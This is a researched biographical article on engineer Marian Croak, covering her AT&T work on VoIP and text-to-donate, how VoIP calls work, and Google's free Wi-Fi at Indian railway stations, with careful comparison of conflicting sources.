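# Marian Croak: her career at AT&T and Google

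## Education, posts and honours

Marian Rogers Croak (born 14 May 1955) is an American engineer who spent 32 years at Bell Labs and AT&T and has worked at Google since 2014. At AT&T she led work on Voice over IP (VoIP), which carries phone calls as data packets over Internet Protocol networks, and she co-invented a system for giving to charity by text message. At Google she first worked on extending internet access, then led engineering teams that kept services such as YouTube running. In February 2021, during a public dispute over Google's treatment of its AI ethics researchers, she took charge of the company's research on responsible AI, Google's name for work on the fairness, safety and social effects of AI systems.

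Marian Croak has held senior posts both in the telephone network's move to internet technology and in the oversight of AI at Google. This combination is rare, and her doctorate in social psychology is an unusual background for either field. Short biographies often credit her alone with the work of large teams, and several mistakes about her posts and prizes recur across profiles.

The degrees and most of the job titles below come from the National Inventors Hall of Fame's fact sheet *10 Things You Need to Know About Marian Croak* (2021). It gives only the years she joined and left each employer, so some of her posts have no firm dates.

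| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Bachelor's degree, Princeton University |
| 1982 | Doctorate, University of Southern California (USC) |
| 1982 | Joins Bell Labs, Human Factors research division |
| Before 2014, year unknown | Vice President of the Services Network in Research and Development, AT&T |
| Before 2014, year unknown | Senior Vice President of Applications and Services Infrastructure, AT&T |
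| Until 2014 (probably her last AT&T post) | Senior Vice President, Domain 2.0 Architecture and Advanced Services Development, AT&T |
| 2014 | Joins Google; Vice President of Access Strategy and Emerging Markets |
| Some years later, until 2021 | Vice President of Site Reliability Engineering for Ads, Corporate Engineering and YouTube, Google |
| February 2021 | Head of Google's responsible AI center; later Vice President, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology |
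| By 2026 | Vice President of Human Centered AI and Foundational ML, Google |

### Education

Croak grew up in New York City. In an interview with the US Patent and Trademark Office, *Positively connected*, she said she went to Catholic schools and then to a public school that has since closed. She remembered a woman who taught her chemistry there, and said she had most admired her father, whose schooling ended at elementary level.

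After Princeton she moved to California for her doctorate. Biographers describe its subject differently. The Hall of Fame's fact sheet calls it "quantitative analysis and psychology", while *Sending Your Voice Over the Internet?*, a profile from USC's Viterbi engineering school, calls it "statistical analysis and social psychology". Croak herself calls the two fields quantitative analysis and social psychology, in an interview quoted on the blog of GetThru, which makes text-messaging software for campaigns.

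In the same passage she describes her dissertation as a study of "societal factors that influence inter-group bias as well as altruistic behavior". Inter-group bias is the tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders. Google, USC and the Hall of Fame don't give the dissertation's title in their biographies, and she doesn't say in her one-sentence description whether she ran experiments, did surveys or analysed existing data. She told the USPTO that as a New Yorker she had often seen people, herself included, walk past others in need, and that she studied the subject to learn what would make people more likely to help.

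Croak has connected this training to her later work more than once. She told USC Viterbi that understanding how social groups work together had informed much of her engineering, which is consistent with her later work on charitable giving and then on fairness in AI. But she was looking back over some four decades, so her remarks are better evidence of how she sees her career than of how the dissertation shaped any particular design.

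### Bell Labs and AT&T, 1982 to 2014

A Bell Labs recruiter noticed Croak at a USC career fair in 1982, according to USC Viterbi, and she started in the Human Factors research division. Human factors is the study of how people use equipment and how to design it to suit them, so her training in social psychology and statistics suited the work. She then moved into network engineering.

The institution she joined was the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. AT&T and Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary, had set up Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925, and its scientists went on to invent the transistor and write the Unix operating system. AT&T reorganised, or changed hands, three times while Croak worked there:

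- In January 1982 AT&T settled a federal antitrust suit by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. Seven regional companies took over local service on 1 January 1984, and AT&T kept long-distance calling, manufacturing and Bell Labs.
- In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies. Lucent took the Bell Labs name and most of the staff. AT&T kept a smaller group of researchers and called their organisation AT&T Labs.
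- In 2005 SBC Communications, which had begun as one of the seven regional companies, bought AT&T and adopted its name.

AT&T already controlled Bell Labs when Croak arrived in 1982, and when it parted with most of Bell Labs in 1996, she stayed with AT&T. Lemelson-MIT's *Marian Croak*, a profile from an invention programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, places her rise through the ranks at AT&T Labs. Most other biographies confuse the relationship between AT&T and Bell Labs. The National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Marian Croak*, her entry on its website, has her starting at "Bell Labs (later AT&T)", and US Black Engineer, a magazine, has Bell Labs becoming part of AT&T only after she arrived. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Marian R. Croak* credits her with more than three decades at "AT&T Bell Laboratories", but the Bell Labs name belonged to another company for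 the last 18 of her 32 years. This affects which institution deserves credit for VoIP, because Croak has said she began working on it in the late 1990s, after the split.

Croak has said that early in her career at Bell Labs, she pointed out in a meeting that divisions of the company were not talking to each other. The other engineers took it badly, and she expected a reprimand when a vice president approached her afterwards, but he thanked her for being honest. She told USC Viterbi that from then on she felt free to speak. She told the USPTO that she first understood the importance of patents at Bell Labs because her colleagues there held inventors in esteem, and that once she had many patents of her own (the total now exceeds 200), she no longer felt she had to prove herself in a room full of scientists.

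By the end of her time at AT&T she was a senior vice president. Biographers report that in this role she had a staff of over 2,000 engineers and computer scientists and a portfolio of over 500 programs, presumably development projects rather than pieces of software. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences and Lemelson-MIT give both figures in nearly the same words, which suggests that both drew on one corporate biography, so their agreement adds little support. The figures are plausible for a senior vice president at a company of AT&T's size, but neither organisation says how many of the 500 programs she started or directed closely.

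Both also connect the figures with the post of Senior Vice President of Applications and Services Infrastructure, which they treat as her final title. It probably was not, because the National Inventors Hall of Fame lists another senior vice presidency above it, for "Domain 2.0 Architecture and Advanced Services Development". The fact sheet lists her Google posts from newest to oldest, and if the AT&T posts follow the same order, the Domain 2.0 job came last. The timing also supports this, since AT&T launched Domain 2.0, its plan to replace specialised network hardware with software running on standard servers, only in 2013, a year before she left.

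Descriptions of her responsibilities have also become grander as they were repeated. Google's *Marian Croak, VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology* describes her as responsible for designing and developing "one of the world's largest" wireless and broadband networks. *Marian Rogers Croak*, a profile from the National Center for Women & Information Technology (NCWIT), has a very similar sentence but omits the words "one of".

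### Google, from 2014

NCWIT reports that Croak joined Google in late 2014 after retiring from AT&T. In *Googler Marian Croak is now in the Inventors Hall of Fame*, an interview on Google's blog (Friedman and Burr, 2021), she said she began by bringing the internet to emerging markets, including a project for public Wi-Fi in Indian railway stations. She then worked on adapting Google's products for new internet users. After a few years she moved to site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's practice of having software engineers keep large online services running, and then to responsible AI. Biographers skip her first post more often than her others. USC Viterbi, for instance, goes straight from her arrival in 2014 to her leadership of reliability engineering.

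Croak also led a Black leadership group at Google while she was in the reliability job. She told the USPTO that as its leader she represented about 4,000 Black employees and worked on racial equity inside and outside the company.

Out-of-date descriptions of Croak's job are common. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences still describes her as expanding internet access in the developing world, a job she left before 2021. NCWIT gives her different titles on two of its pages. The one that seems newer, Vice President of Human Centered AI and Foundational ML, fits US Black Engineer's account of her work in 2026.

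Croak has sat on the boards of Catalyst, which promotes women in business; the National Action Council for Minorities in Engineering; and the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions, which develops technical standards. She also advises USC's engineering school.

### Honours

Croak received one group of honours in her last years at AT&T and another from 2022 onward, after more than seven years at Google.

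In 2013 the Research & Development Council of New Jersey gave Croak its Edison Patent Award for the text-to-donate patent. She holds the patent with Hossein Eslambolchi, who was a senior AT&T executive when they devised the system in 2005. Many profiles, including NCWIT's, credit her with Edison Patent Awards for both 2013 and 2014. The National Inventors Hall of Fame fact sheet lists one Edison Patent Award, from 2013, and a different prize for 2014, the Edison Best New Product Award, Gold. The fact sheet is a secondary source for both prizes, but it is more specific, and a biographer shortening a list is more likely to merge two prizes with similar names than to invent a separate name for one. A best-new-product award honours something a company has brought to market rather than a specific invention and its named inventors, so the 2014 prize is weaker evidence of Croak's own contribution.

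Also in 2014, she received a Black Engineer of the Year award for Outstanding Technical Contribution in Industry, a category prize separate from the overall Black Engineer of the Year title. According to US Black Engineer (2022), John Donovan, who ran technology and network operations at AT&T, presented her award.

Sources differ on the year in which Croak entered the hall of fame of Women in Technology International (WITI). NCWIT gives 2013, as does an old copy of Wikipedia's *Marian Croak*. Others give 2016 and cite WITI's own list of members. The National Inventors Hall of Fame records the honour without a year. NCWIT's profile reads as if Croak or Google supplied it, which is some reason to prefer 2013, but the year remains uncertain.

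Her best-known honour is her place in the National Inventors Hall of Fame, a non-profit organisation that works with the US patent office. In its announcement of 21 September 2021, the organisation credited her with making VoIP "a practical reality by enabling reliability and high quality" (National Inventors Hall of Fame, 2021). This is a more modest claim than many headlines make, because it credits her with making an existing idea work well rather than with thinking of it first. The organisation links the honour to US Patent 7,599,359, which covers a method of monitoring performance across a network.

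Sources date the honour differently because the Hall of Fame merged two years of selections. It announced 22 people in 2020, added Croak's group in 2021, and inducted everyone together on 5 May 2022 as the class of 2022. Friedman and Burr call it the combined class of 2020/2021, after the years in which the Hall of Fame chose its members. On the day of the 2021 announcement, more than seven months before the induction, they also told Croak that she was "being inducted". WTOP's *Hall of Fame inventor ‘thrilled’ to play role in pandemic-era video, audio* (2022) confirms that the induction took place in May 2022, so 2022 is the right year to cite. Sources also differ on the size of the class. The Hall of Fame's announcement gives five new names and a total of 27, whereas an NPR story, WHYY's *Meet the first two Black women to be inducted*, gives seven and 29.

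Croak and Patricia Bath, an ophthalmologist who invented a laser technique for removing cataracts and who died in 2019, were the first Black women chosen in the Hall of Fame's nearly fifty-year history. They entered in the same class, so neither alone was the first. WHYY reported that the Hall had by then honoured some 600 inventors, including 48 women and 30 Black inventors. Croak seemed untroubled by the wait, telling WTOP that there is often a long lag between an invention and its recognition.

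The National Academy of Engineering and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her in the same year. The engineering academy cited her "technical and managerial leadership". The American Academy elected her in computer sciences, and its profile describes her as best known for developing VoIP.

IEEE, the international professional association for electrical engineers, awarded Croak its 2026 Founders Medal. IEEE's list of medals describes the award as recognising contributions to the "leadership, planning, and administration of affairs of great value" to the profession; a separate medal, named after Alexander Graham Bell, is for advances in communications science. Croak's citation, as reproduced by longform.social, begins "For leadership in communication networks, including acceleration of digital equity" and goes on to mention responsible AI. IEEE's press release (2025) put more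 weight on invention, saying that she had pioneered VoIP technologies and mobile donation platforms. NCWIT says she received the medal for "technical and managerial leadership in the implementation of packet voice networking", but it has almost certainly taken this from the National Academy of Engineering's citation, which opens the same way.

IEEE presented its medals in New York on 24 April 2026. That year NCWIT also named Croak its Pioneer in Tech, for her technical contributions, leadership and "enduring impact on communications technology and responsible innovation". Google released a documentary about her, *The Art of Possible*. US Black Engineer reported that the filmmakers used Google's AI video tools to create scenes for which no historical footage existed.

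## Voice over IP and text-to-donate at AT&T

When Croak joined AT&T in 1982, its telephone network used circuit switching. When someone dialled a number, the exchanges along the route reserved a channel between the two callers and held it until one of them hung up. On digital links, the channel carried 64,000 bits per second (64 kbit/s) in each direction, whether or not anyone was talking. Reserving the channel kept the sound steady because other traffic could not interfere, but it wasted capacity because one person is usually silent while the other speaks.

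Packet switching cuts data into separately addressed packets, which share the network's links with other traffic. This uses capacity better but doesn't guarantee when a packet will arrive. Callers notice a half-second delay in speech that would go unnoticed in an email, so much of VoIP engineering consists of hiding the unpredictable timing from them.

### How a VoIP call works

The messages that set up a VoIP call travel separately from the speech. Croak and Eslambolchi (2006), in *Method and apparatus for routing calls to an alternative endpoint*, a Canadian patent application, trace the set-up of a call from an internet phone to an ordinary phone on a broadband line:

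1. The internet phone sends a set-up message to a gateway at the edge of the carrier's network.
2. The gateway passes the message to a call controller, which manages calls across the whole network.
3. The controller asks a server for whatever it needs to complete the call, such as the internet address that matches the dialled number.
4. The controller sends a set-up message to the gateway nearest the person called. That gateway forwards it to an adaptor on the broadband line, which rings the phone.
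5. When the person answers, an acknowledgement travels back to the caller, and the controller gives the two gateways the details of the call.

The gateways then exchange the speech directly, so the controller doesn't have to carry it.

To turn speech into data, the phone measures the sound wave 8,000 times a second and stores each measurement in 8 bits. That makes 64,000 bits a second, the same rate as the old reserved channel. The phone typically collects 20 milliseconds of speech at a time, or 1,280 bits (160 bytes). It adds 40 bytes of headers: 20 for the Internet Protocol (IP), which include the addresses; 8 for the User Datagram Protocol, which directs the packet to the right program; and 12 for the Real-time Transport Protocol, which numbers and time-stamps it. The phone sends 50 of these 200-byte packets a second, or 80,000 bits a second in each direction, a quarter more than the speech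 alone.

The overhead depends on how much speech goes into each packet:

| Speech per packet | Voice data | With headers | Packets per second | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 80 bytes | 120 bytes | 100 | 96 kbit/s |
| 20 ms | 160 bytes | 200 bytes | 50 | 80 kbit/s |
| 40 ms | 320 bytes | 360 bytes | 25 | 72 kbit/s |

Longer packets save capacity, but the phone has to wait longer to fill each one, and losing one removes more speech.

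Routers read each packet's address and pass it on towards its destination. At the far end, software puts the packets back in order, turns the measurements back into a sound wave and plays it. Three things can go wrong on the way:

- **Delay.** Above roughly 150 ms in each direction, people start to talk over each other. Filling the packet uses up 20 ms of this before the speech has gone anywhere.
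- **Jitter.** Packets leave every 20 ms but arrive at uneven intervals. The receiver therefore holds them briefly in a buffer and plays them out at a steady pace. If it holds them for 60 ms, a packet that runs 50 ms late does no harm, but one that runs 80 ms late has missed its turn. A longer buffer would save that packet at the price of more delay.
- **Loss.** A single missing packet leaves a gap of 20 ms, which software can often cover by repeating the sound just before it. Ten in a row remove a fifth of a second, enough to lose a syllable. Resending rarely helps, because the replacement would arrive too late to play.

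How people judge a call also depends on when the damage occurs. According to IT World Canada's *Trying to measure VoIP call quality*, AT&T researchers found that moving a burst of noise from the start of a call to the end could greatly change the quality listeners perceived. An average loss rate for the whole call would not reflect this effect.

### The case for Internet Protocol

Croak told WTOP that calls dropped in her team's first experiments, and that the sound was so muddy that listeners couldn't understand it. Colleagues called the internet a "toy" that would go away, according to USC Viterbi, and argued that it couldn't match the telephone network's quality or scale. Croak later told Friedman and Burr that the doubters had been right at the time, and that their criticism led her to problems she hadn't thought of.

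Croak argued that AT&T was paying for separate voice and data networks when one could carry both, and that a competitor would switch to a single network first if AT&T didn't. In a 2014 remark quoted in College Board's *Pioneers in Computer Science*, she said that she had to "advocate—loudly!" and that she began by finding a few coworkers who agreed with her.

Many biographies add that her team had to defeat a rival technology, Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), which was the telephone industry's form of packet switching. ATM split all traffic into 53-byte cells, each with 48 bytes of content, and sent them along a path the network had set up in advance, with capacity reserved if the traffic needed it. This had advantages for voice. Speech at 64 kbit/s fills a cell in 6 ms, compared with 20 ms for a typical VoIP packet, and the cell headers raise the rate to only about 71 kbit/s.

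Croak's argument that running two networks was wasteful also supported ATM, which was meant to carry voice and data on one network. The stronger reason to prefer IP was that computers and their software already used it, while ATM needed its own switches and a connection set up in advance. IP's larger headers also mattered less as links became faster.

There is little evidence that the ATM story was part of Croak's own career. Cobb Technologies, a business-technology vendor, tells it on its blog and says ATM was the favoured option when she started at Bell Labs. But she started in 1982, and international standards bodies adopted ATM only in the late 1980s. In her interviews with Google, USC Viterbi and the USPTO, Croak describes a struggle against defenders of the existing phone network and doesn't mention ATM.

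The industry did argue over the two protocols, with what AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, described as "an almost religious intensity". Companies were still adopting ATM when Croak's team was working on VoIP. *Verizon Puts Voice in a Packet* (Wagner, 2002) reported that Verizon had just equipped two switching centres to carry phone calls over ATM. It is therefore plausible that her team had to argue against ATM at AT&T, but the details are uncertain. "TCP/IP", the usual name for what the team chose, is slightly misleading because it refers to the whole family of internet protocols, and live speech usually does without TCP, the protocol that resends lost data.

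Croak has given different accounts of when the work began. She told USC Viterbi that the first experiments came before the web browser, which would mean the early 1990s, but told Friedman and Burr that she began in the late 1990s, when Netscape's browser was already in use. Perhaps small experiments came first and the larger effort followed.

Eventually AT&T's senior leaders adopted VoIP for the core network, and some of its former opponents joined Croak's organisation. She told the USPTO that millions of customers could try VoIP before it was perfected, while her team kept improving it as they used it. AT&T began selling a home VoIP service, CallVantage, in 2004, but the change to the core network also affected people who had never bought an internet phone. In the network that Croak and Eslambolchi describe, gateways convert calls from ordinary phones into packets and back, so callers could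 use VoIP without knowing it.

### The patents

The Hall of Fame cited US Patent 7,599,359, which dates from October 2009, in honouring Croak. The excerpt in PatSnap's *Method and apparatus for monitoring end-to-end performance in a network* treats VoIP networks as existing technology and deals with a problem in running them. The patent doesn't cover VoIP itself, so a WTOP photo caption was wrong to describe her as holding "the patent for Voice over Internet Protocol".

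A carrier that measures only its core network doesn't measure the service its customers receive, because a call also crosses a broadband line or a local office network and passes through an adaptor or phone at each end. If the core lost one packet in a thousand and a customer's broadband line lost three in a hundred, the carrier's instruments would show an excellent network while the customer heard broken speech. The patent extends monitoring to the customer's end of the connection so that the carrier can find and fix such faults quickly. This fits Croak's own description of her work as mostly about reliability.

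The Canadian application that traces the set-up of a call is about what to do when a call can't get through. A subscriber registers a second number, such as a mobile or a relative's phone. If a network fault makes the first number unreachable, the controller sends the call to the second, using the ordinary telephone network if necessary. Another Canadian application by Croak and Eslambolchi (2006) concerns call waiting. Someone already on a call would have to take the phone away from their ear to see who else was ringing, so the network quietly speaks the new caller's name or number to them while the conversation continues. Both Canadian applications lapsed, but their American counterparts may not have.

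Croak is often credited with more than 200 patents, which the National Inventors Hall of Fame fact sheet specifies are US patents. She is a named inventor on each, often with others, and a patent may cover only a small feature. USC Viterbi describes all of them as relating to VoIP, but NCWIT says nearly half do, and College Board counts more than 100. About 100 is a reasonable estimate. A precise figure would depend on the definition, because many of her patents, including the text-to-donate patent, involve a VoIP network but are about something else.

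Croak shares a large part of her patents with Eslambolchi, but the exact number is uncertain. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists 418 patents for him. Among 25 consecutive entries, granted between 11 May and 21 September 2010, 18 name Croak as his only co-inventor. The whole list can't have the same proportion, since that would give them about 300 joint patents. The 18 include methods for recovering emergency calls after a failure and for "tiered flat rate pricing", and a "network based interior design application". So many grants in under five months suggest that the pair were filing ideas in bulk around a new network. The patents don't show what each of them contributed.

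### Was she the "inventor of VoIP"?

Engineers were sending live speech over packet networks before Croak had finished her first degree. According to *A Brief Prehistory of VoIP* (Casner, 2021), the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US defence department, proposed the idea in 1973. In 1974 researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory spoke with partners in California over the ARPANET, ARPA's experimental computer network. The Internet Protocol didn't exist yet, so strictly this was packet voice, not VoIP. But by 1982, the year Croak joined Bell Labs, the same research programme had carried speech and conference calls over an early internet that linked land, radio and satellite networks.

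A commercial product also preceded AT&T's service. IEEE Spectrum's *Voice Over IP* identifies Internet Phone, which the Israeli company VocalTec launched in 1995, as the first commercial VoIP application. It cost $59 and needed a Windows PC with a modem of at least 14.4 kbit/s, according to the University of Cambridge's *Internet Phone from VocalTec*. Uncompressed speech required 80 kbit/s, more than five times what a 14.4 kbit/s modem could carry, so VocalTec compressed it to about 10 kbit/s. *VocalTec Releases "Internet Phone," the First Internet VoIP Application* credits the company's founders with an adjustable jitter buffer that also handled lost and out-of-order packets.

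Internet Phone could reach only people who used the same service. Similarly, Croak told Friedman and Burr that existing voice technologies for the internet were proprietary and didn't scale. Her team wanted an open system that could handle billions of calls a day. Making VoIP dependable enough to take over a national telephone company's traffic was arguably harder than sending speech in packets.

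Lemelson-MIT therefore overstates Croak's role when it credits her with "establishing the fundamentals" of VoIP. College Board is more accurate in saying that the technology "has many parents", but it adds that VoIP would be unlikely to exist without her. Given the earlier work, someone else would almost certainly have built it. AT&T might have adopted it later or less well without her, but the evidence for her influence there comes largely from her own recollections.

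### From American Idol to text-to-donate

Croak traces the idea for text-to-donate, which adds the donor's gift to the phone bill, to the TV talent contest *American Idol*. Viewers voted by calling toll-free numbers, and so many called at once that the network overloaded. She told the USPTO that she spent a lot of time looking after the network during the show, when engineers had to shift traffic from one point to another. Text voting eased the load by keeping votes off the voice network. Salon's *American Idol gave rise to text–to–donate fundraising* dates AT&T's part in text voting to 2003.

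USC Viterbi credits Croak and her team with devising the text-voting system. Her team may well have designed part of it, but her employer ran the long-distance and toll-free network. In 2003, the voters' mobile service came from AT&T Wireless, which had been a separate company since 2001. Cingular Wireless bought it in 2004.

As Croak watched Hurricane Katrina devastate the Gulf Coast at the end of August 2005, she thought that a system like the one used for votes could handle donations. AT&T applied for a patent that October, and the patent office granted US Patent 7,715,368 on 11 May 2010. In the patented method, the network identifies the charity from the donor's request, passes the money on and adds the amount to the donor's bill.

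By October, however, American mobile carriers had already been running such a service for weeks. Verizon (2005) told its customers how to give to the American Red Cross:

1. The donor texted the word "help" to the number 24357, which spells 2HELP.
2. A reply asked the donor to confirm a gift of $5.
3. The donor answered "Y".
4. Verizon added $5 to the next monthly bill and passed the full amount to the Red Cross.

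A donor could give by text up to five times. Verizon began on 2 September and the rest of the industry joined four days later, according to The NonProfit Times' *Text Messaging Connects With Donors*. The magazine's list of eight participating brands doesn't include AT&T.

### The sums raised

The Hall of Fame says, without giving a source, that Croak's system raised $130,000 after Katrina. That figure is close to the total for the industry's joint appeal, which The NonProfit Times puts at nearly $115,000 and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Mixed Signals on Text Messages* (2007) at $116,000. Cingular also ran a separate appeal, texting its subscribers to ask for $1.99 each, and raised more than $316,000. Together, the two appeals raised about $431,000, which probably explains the $400,000 that Ortutay (2010) gives for Katrina in *Haiti text donations to Red Cross pass $5M*.

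The Red Cross raised more than $2 billion for Katrina's victims, according to The New York Times' *Group Questions Cellphone Fund-Raising*, and all these sums were tiny by comparison. USC Viterbi's suggestion that text-to-donate led to the organisation's largest response ever is therefore wrong, at least in terms of money raised.

Fees held back text donations in the following years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that carriers normally kept up to 60% of any payment made by text and waived their cut only for special appeals, such as the one for Katrina. Donors could still face ordinary message charges. At 15 cents a text, a donor who gave $20 in four $5 texts paid 60 cents extra.

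Text donations grew sharply after the Haiti earthquake of 12 January 2010. A Red Cross test of text fundraising the day before the earthquake had been unsuccessful, according to Barrali (2010). Two days after the earthquake, Ortutay reported that $10 text donations had reached $5.1 million and were growing by roughly $200,000 an hour.

Published totals for text donations to Haiti differ mainly because they seem to cover different appeals. Salon's figure of more than $30 million covers donations from people who texted "Haiti" to the Red Cross's number. Mobile Transaction, a website about mobile payments, reported that the Red Cross alone raised $29 million in fifteen days. Other charities had their own numbers, including the musician Wyclef Jean's charity, Yéle, which collected $5 a message. Pew Research Center's *Real Time Charitable Giving* (2012) gives a total of more than $43 million for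 the months after the earthquake, which is the better figure to cite for text giving as a whole. Pew's figure of 4.3 million separate gifts is less certain because Pew calculated it by dividing the total by $10.

### How much credit belongs to Croak?

Croak and Eslambolchi patented a way of donating by text, but others had already thought of the idea and used it. More than a year before AT&T filed, *Mobiledonator offers SMS donations service on any mobile network* (Lake, 2004) described a British service that let people start a donation with a text message. According to The NonProfit Times, European Red Cross societies had taken donations by text for years, and Greek donors gave more than six million euros this way after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. In the United States, Verizon and the charity CARE ran a text appeal for tsunami relief in early 2005 that raised about $20,000.

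The link between the patent and the Haiti money is also weak. The patent office granted the patent four months after the earthquake, and the mGive Foundation, a non-profit, channelled the gifts to the Red Cross. The foundation's director told Salon that the carriers' appeals for the tsunami and Katrina had partly inspired mGive's founder. The Hall of Fame writes that Croak's technology raised the $43 million, but it offers no evidence that mGive or the carriers built on her design.

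The connection with *American Idol* is better documented, though it also involves another company. Cingular ran its Katrina appeal on the same messaging platform it used for the show's votes, and raised far more than the joint appeal did. If Croak's team helped design the original voting system, she may deserve some indirect credit for that money.

AT&T didn't use the patent to stop others from adopting the technology. USC Viterbi reports that Croak and her team made it "freely available". Salon reports only that AT&T was not trying to make it proprietary, which is a weaker commitment than a formal free licence. "Everybody can use it," Croak told Salon. She also said she hadn't thought much about the patent at the time because it was one of so many.

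## Internet access and site reliability at Google, 2014 to 2021

Croak's first post at Google, vice president of access strategy and emerging markets, dealt with limited internet access. In late 2015 only a quarter of India's 1.2 billion people were online, most of them through cheap smartphones, according to *Google CEO outlines vision to bring millions of Indians online* (2015). Even people with smartphones often lacked a good connection. In *Google for India*, Sengupta (2016) listed the obstacles new users faced as low-powered phones, slow second-generation (2G) mobile connections and very little data.

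Google's access division planned to choose technologies according to how crowded an area was. Geng Lin, its head of engineering for emerging markets, outlined the plan in a talk covered in IEEE Communications Society's *Google’s Internet Access for Emerging Markets* (2016). Crowded areas would get fibre-optic cable and ground-based radio, less crowded areas would get high-altitude balloons and ground-based radio, and the least crowded would get balloons and satellites. Indian railway stations were an obvious place to try the first combination because they had crowds and fibre.

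### Wi-Fi at Indian railway stations

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the station project in September 2015, when India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited the company's headquarters. Google planned to equip 400 stations. Pichai (2015) wrote in *Bringing the Internet to more Indians* that about 100 million Indians had started using the internet in the previous year.

Its two state-owned partners were Indian Railways, which ran the stations, and RailTel, a telecoms company that owned more than 45,000 km of fibre along the tracks. Minhas (2015) reported in *Google to launch free and fast wi-fi at Mumbai Central station* that RailTel would be the internet provider and Google would supply the wireless network. Passengers knew the service by RailTel's brand name, RailWire.

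A connection worked as follows:

1. The passenger entered a mobile number, received a one-time code by text message and typed it in.
2. The phone exchanged data by radio with an access point on the platform.
3. Google's software, running in its data centres, managed the connection. It did the job of an evolved packet core, the part of a mobile network that checks who users are and sets up their sessions.
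4. RailTel's fibre carried the data between the station and the wider internet.

Google also monitored the stations from its data centres, so the stations needed few maintenance staff. Lin said the service was available 99.94% of the time in the week before his talk in April 2016, which is about six minutes of downtime. This was a good result, but it covered only one week and ten stations.

Each access point shares its capacity among all the phones connected to it, so a single powerful transmitter would have slowed down as a platform filled up. Gadgets 360's *Inside Google's RailWire Project Which Provides Free Internet That Works* describes passengers at a Delhi station as being within range of three or four "switches", two on their own platform and the rest on neighbouring ones. These were presumably access points, since network switches don't normally transmit by radio.

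The first station, Mumbai Central, went live in January 2016. An Associated Press photograph in *Mumbai travelers log on as Google starts train station Wi-Fi* (2016) shows railway workers using the service there on 22 January. Google's figures, from its announcements and its staff, show how the project grew:

| Date | Stations | Users per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 1 | Not published |
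| September 2016 | 50 | 3.5 million |
| December 2016 | 100 | Not published |
| 2017 | 140 | At least 5 million |
| June 2018 | 400 | Over 8 million |

The last row comes from *400 Wi-Fi enabled train stations in India and counting* (Sengupta, 2018). Between September 2016 and June 2018, the number of stations grew eightfold, while the number of users slightly more than doubled. Average use therefore fell from 70,000 people per station per month to about 20,000, probably because Google had connected the busiest stations first. Even the lower figure may be too high for the stations alone, because by 2018 the programme, renamed Google Station, also covered other public places, including 150 locations in the city of Pune.

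IEEE Communications Society reported that Croak saw a potential for 10 million people to use the Wi-Fi each day by the end of 2016. Actual use never came close to that number, and she may not have predicted it. Minhas quotes her as saying that ten million people "pass through" the first 100 stations. Azad (2016), in *High-speed Wi-Fi rolls into 100th railway station in India*, also gives 10 million as the number of people passing through each day. Someone probably mistook the number of passengers for a forecast of users.

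Gulzar Azad, who ran the programme in India, also wrote that 15,000 people a day were using the internet for the first time at the stations. Google said that more than 10,000 Indians were coming online every hour that year, or 240,000 a day, so the 100 stations accounted for roughly 6% of the total. Azad didn't explain how Google knew that someone had never been online before, and the login required a phone that could already receive text messages.

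### Paying for the service

The service was free, but Google wanted the project to support itself eventually. At first passengers got an hour at high speed, then a slower connection. By 2017 Google had cut the fast period to half an hour at over 24 Mbit/s, after which the speed dropped to about 1 Mbit/s. The average session in 2018 used 350 MB, which would take about two minutes to download at the higher speed and 47 minutes at the lower one.

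Google considered several ways to cover its costs. Croak said in December 2015 that it was exploring sponsorship "so that the end user never has to pay for the internet". The Quint's *Here’s What You Need to Know About Google’s Free WiFi in India* explained that sponsors would pay Google to advertise on the service's web pages. Four months later Lin said that Google planned to offer a paid service in the long term, alongside some free access. In 2017 passengers saw one advertisement, on the login page, and Google was still looking for a lasting model with its partners.

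Lin expected running costs of less than a dollar per user per month, not counting fibre bandwidth. If the true figure was 50 cents, 8 million users would have cost $48 million a year before bandwidth. One advertisement at login would probably not have covered that, but Google could also hope to gain from extra searches and YouTube views. Azad argued that people who got used to fast internet at stations would use more of it at home.

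### Why Google withdrew

Google announced in February 2020 that it would wind down the programme worldwide that year. *Five years, 400+ stations and thousands of locations later; Reimagining our role* (Sengupta, 2020) gave two main reasons. Mobile data in India had become 95% cheaper in five years, and users there consumed close to 10 GB a month on average. The technical requirements and infrastructure of Google's partners also varied by country, which made the programme hard to expand and sustain.

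Prices had begun to fall well before then. Reliance Jio, a mobile operator, entered the Indian market in 2016 with very cheap data. Azad called its arrival "a learning experience" but told Gadgets 360 that the stations had not lost users. Later figures support his claim, since use kept growing until at least mid-2018. Cheap data seems to have weakened the case for paying for the service while passengers were still using it. Sengupta didn't say how much sponsors had contributed, so it is unclear how far money influenced the decision.

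RailTel planned to continue the Wi-Fi service after Google's withdrawal at the 415 stations where Google had provided technical support, Alawadhi and Jacob reported in *Google to wind down free WiFi services under Station programme globally*.

### Croak's part in the project

Croak helped present the plan at Google for India, a company event in New Delhi on 16 December 2015. Pichai gave the timetable, and Croak explained how the service would work and who might pay for it. She said Google would build Wi-Fi on top of the existing fibre and use multiple access points to keep speeds stable.

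She also promised open access. "It is not our intention to provide a walled garden," she said. A walled garden is a service that limits users to selected websites. Critics in India were attacking Facebook for offering free access to a limited set of sites, and the country's telecoms regulator effectively banned such offers in February 2016. Google's service gave access to the whole internet, as Croak had promised.

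Her other documented talk was at the Wireless Global Congress in San Jose, California. Wireless Broadband Alliance's *Show Guide 2016* (2016) lists a fifteen-minute keynote by Croak on 16 November called "Connectivity in the Emerging Markets". In a one-sentence summary in *Looking back at the 2016 Wireless Global Congress San Jose* (2016), the alliance, an industry group that promotes Wi-Fi, said she discussed the launch of connectivity in emerging markets and how operators deal with poverty and remoteness. Free station Wi-Fi helped with poverty but did much less for remote places. Sengupta acknowledged in 2018 that many Indians neither lived nor worked near a station.

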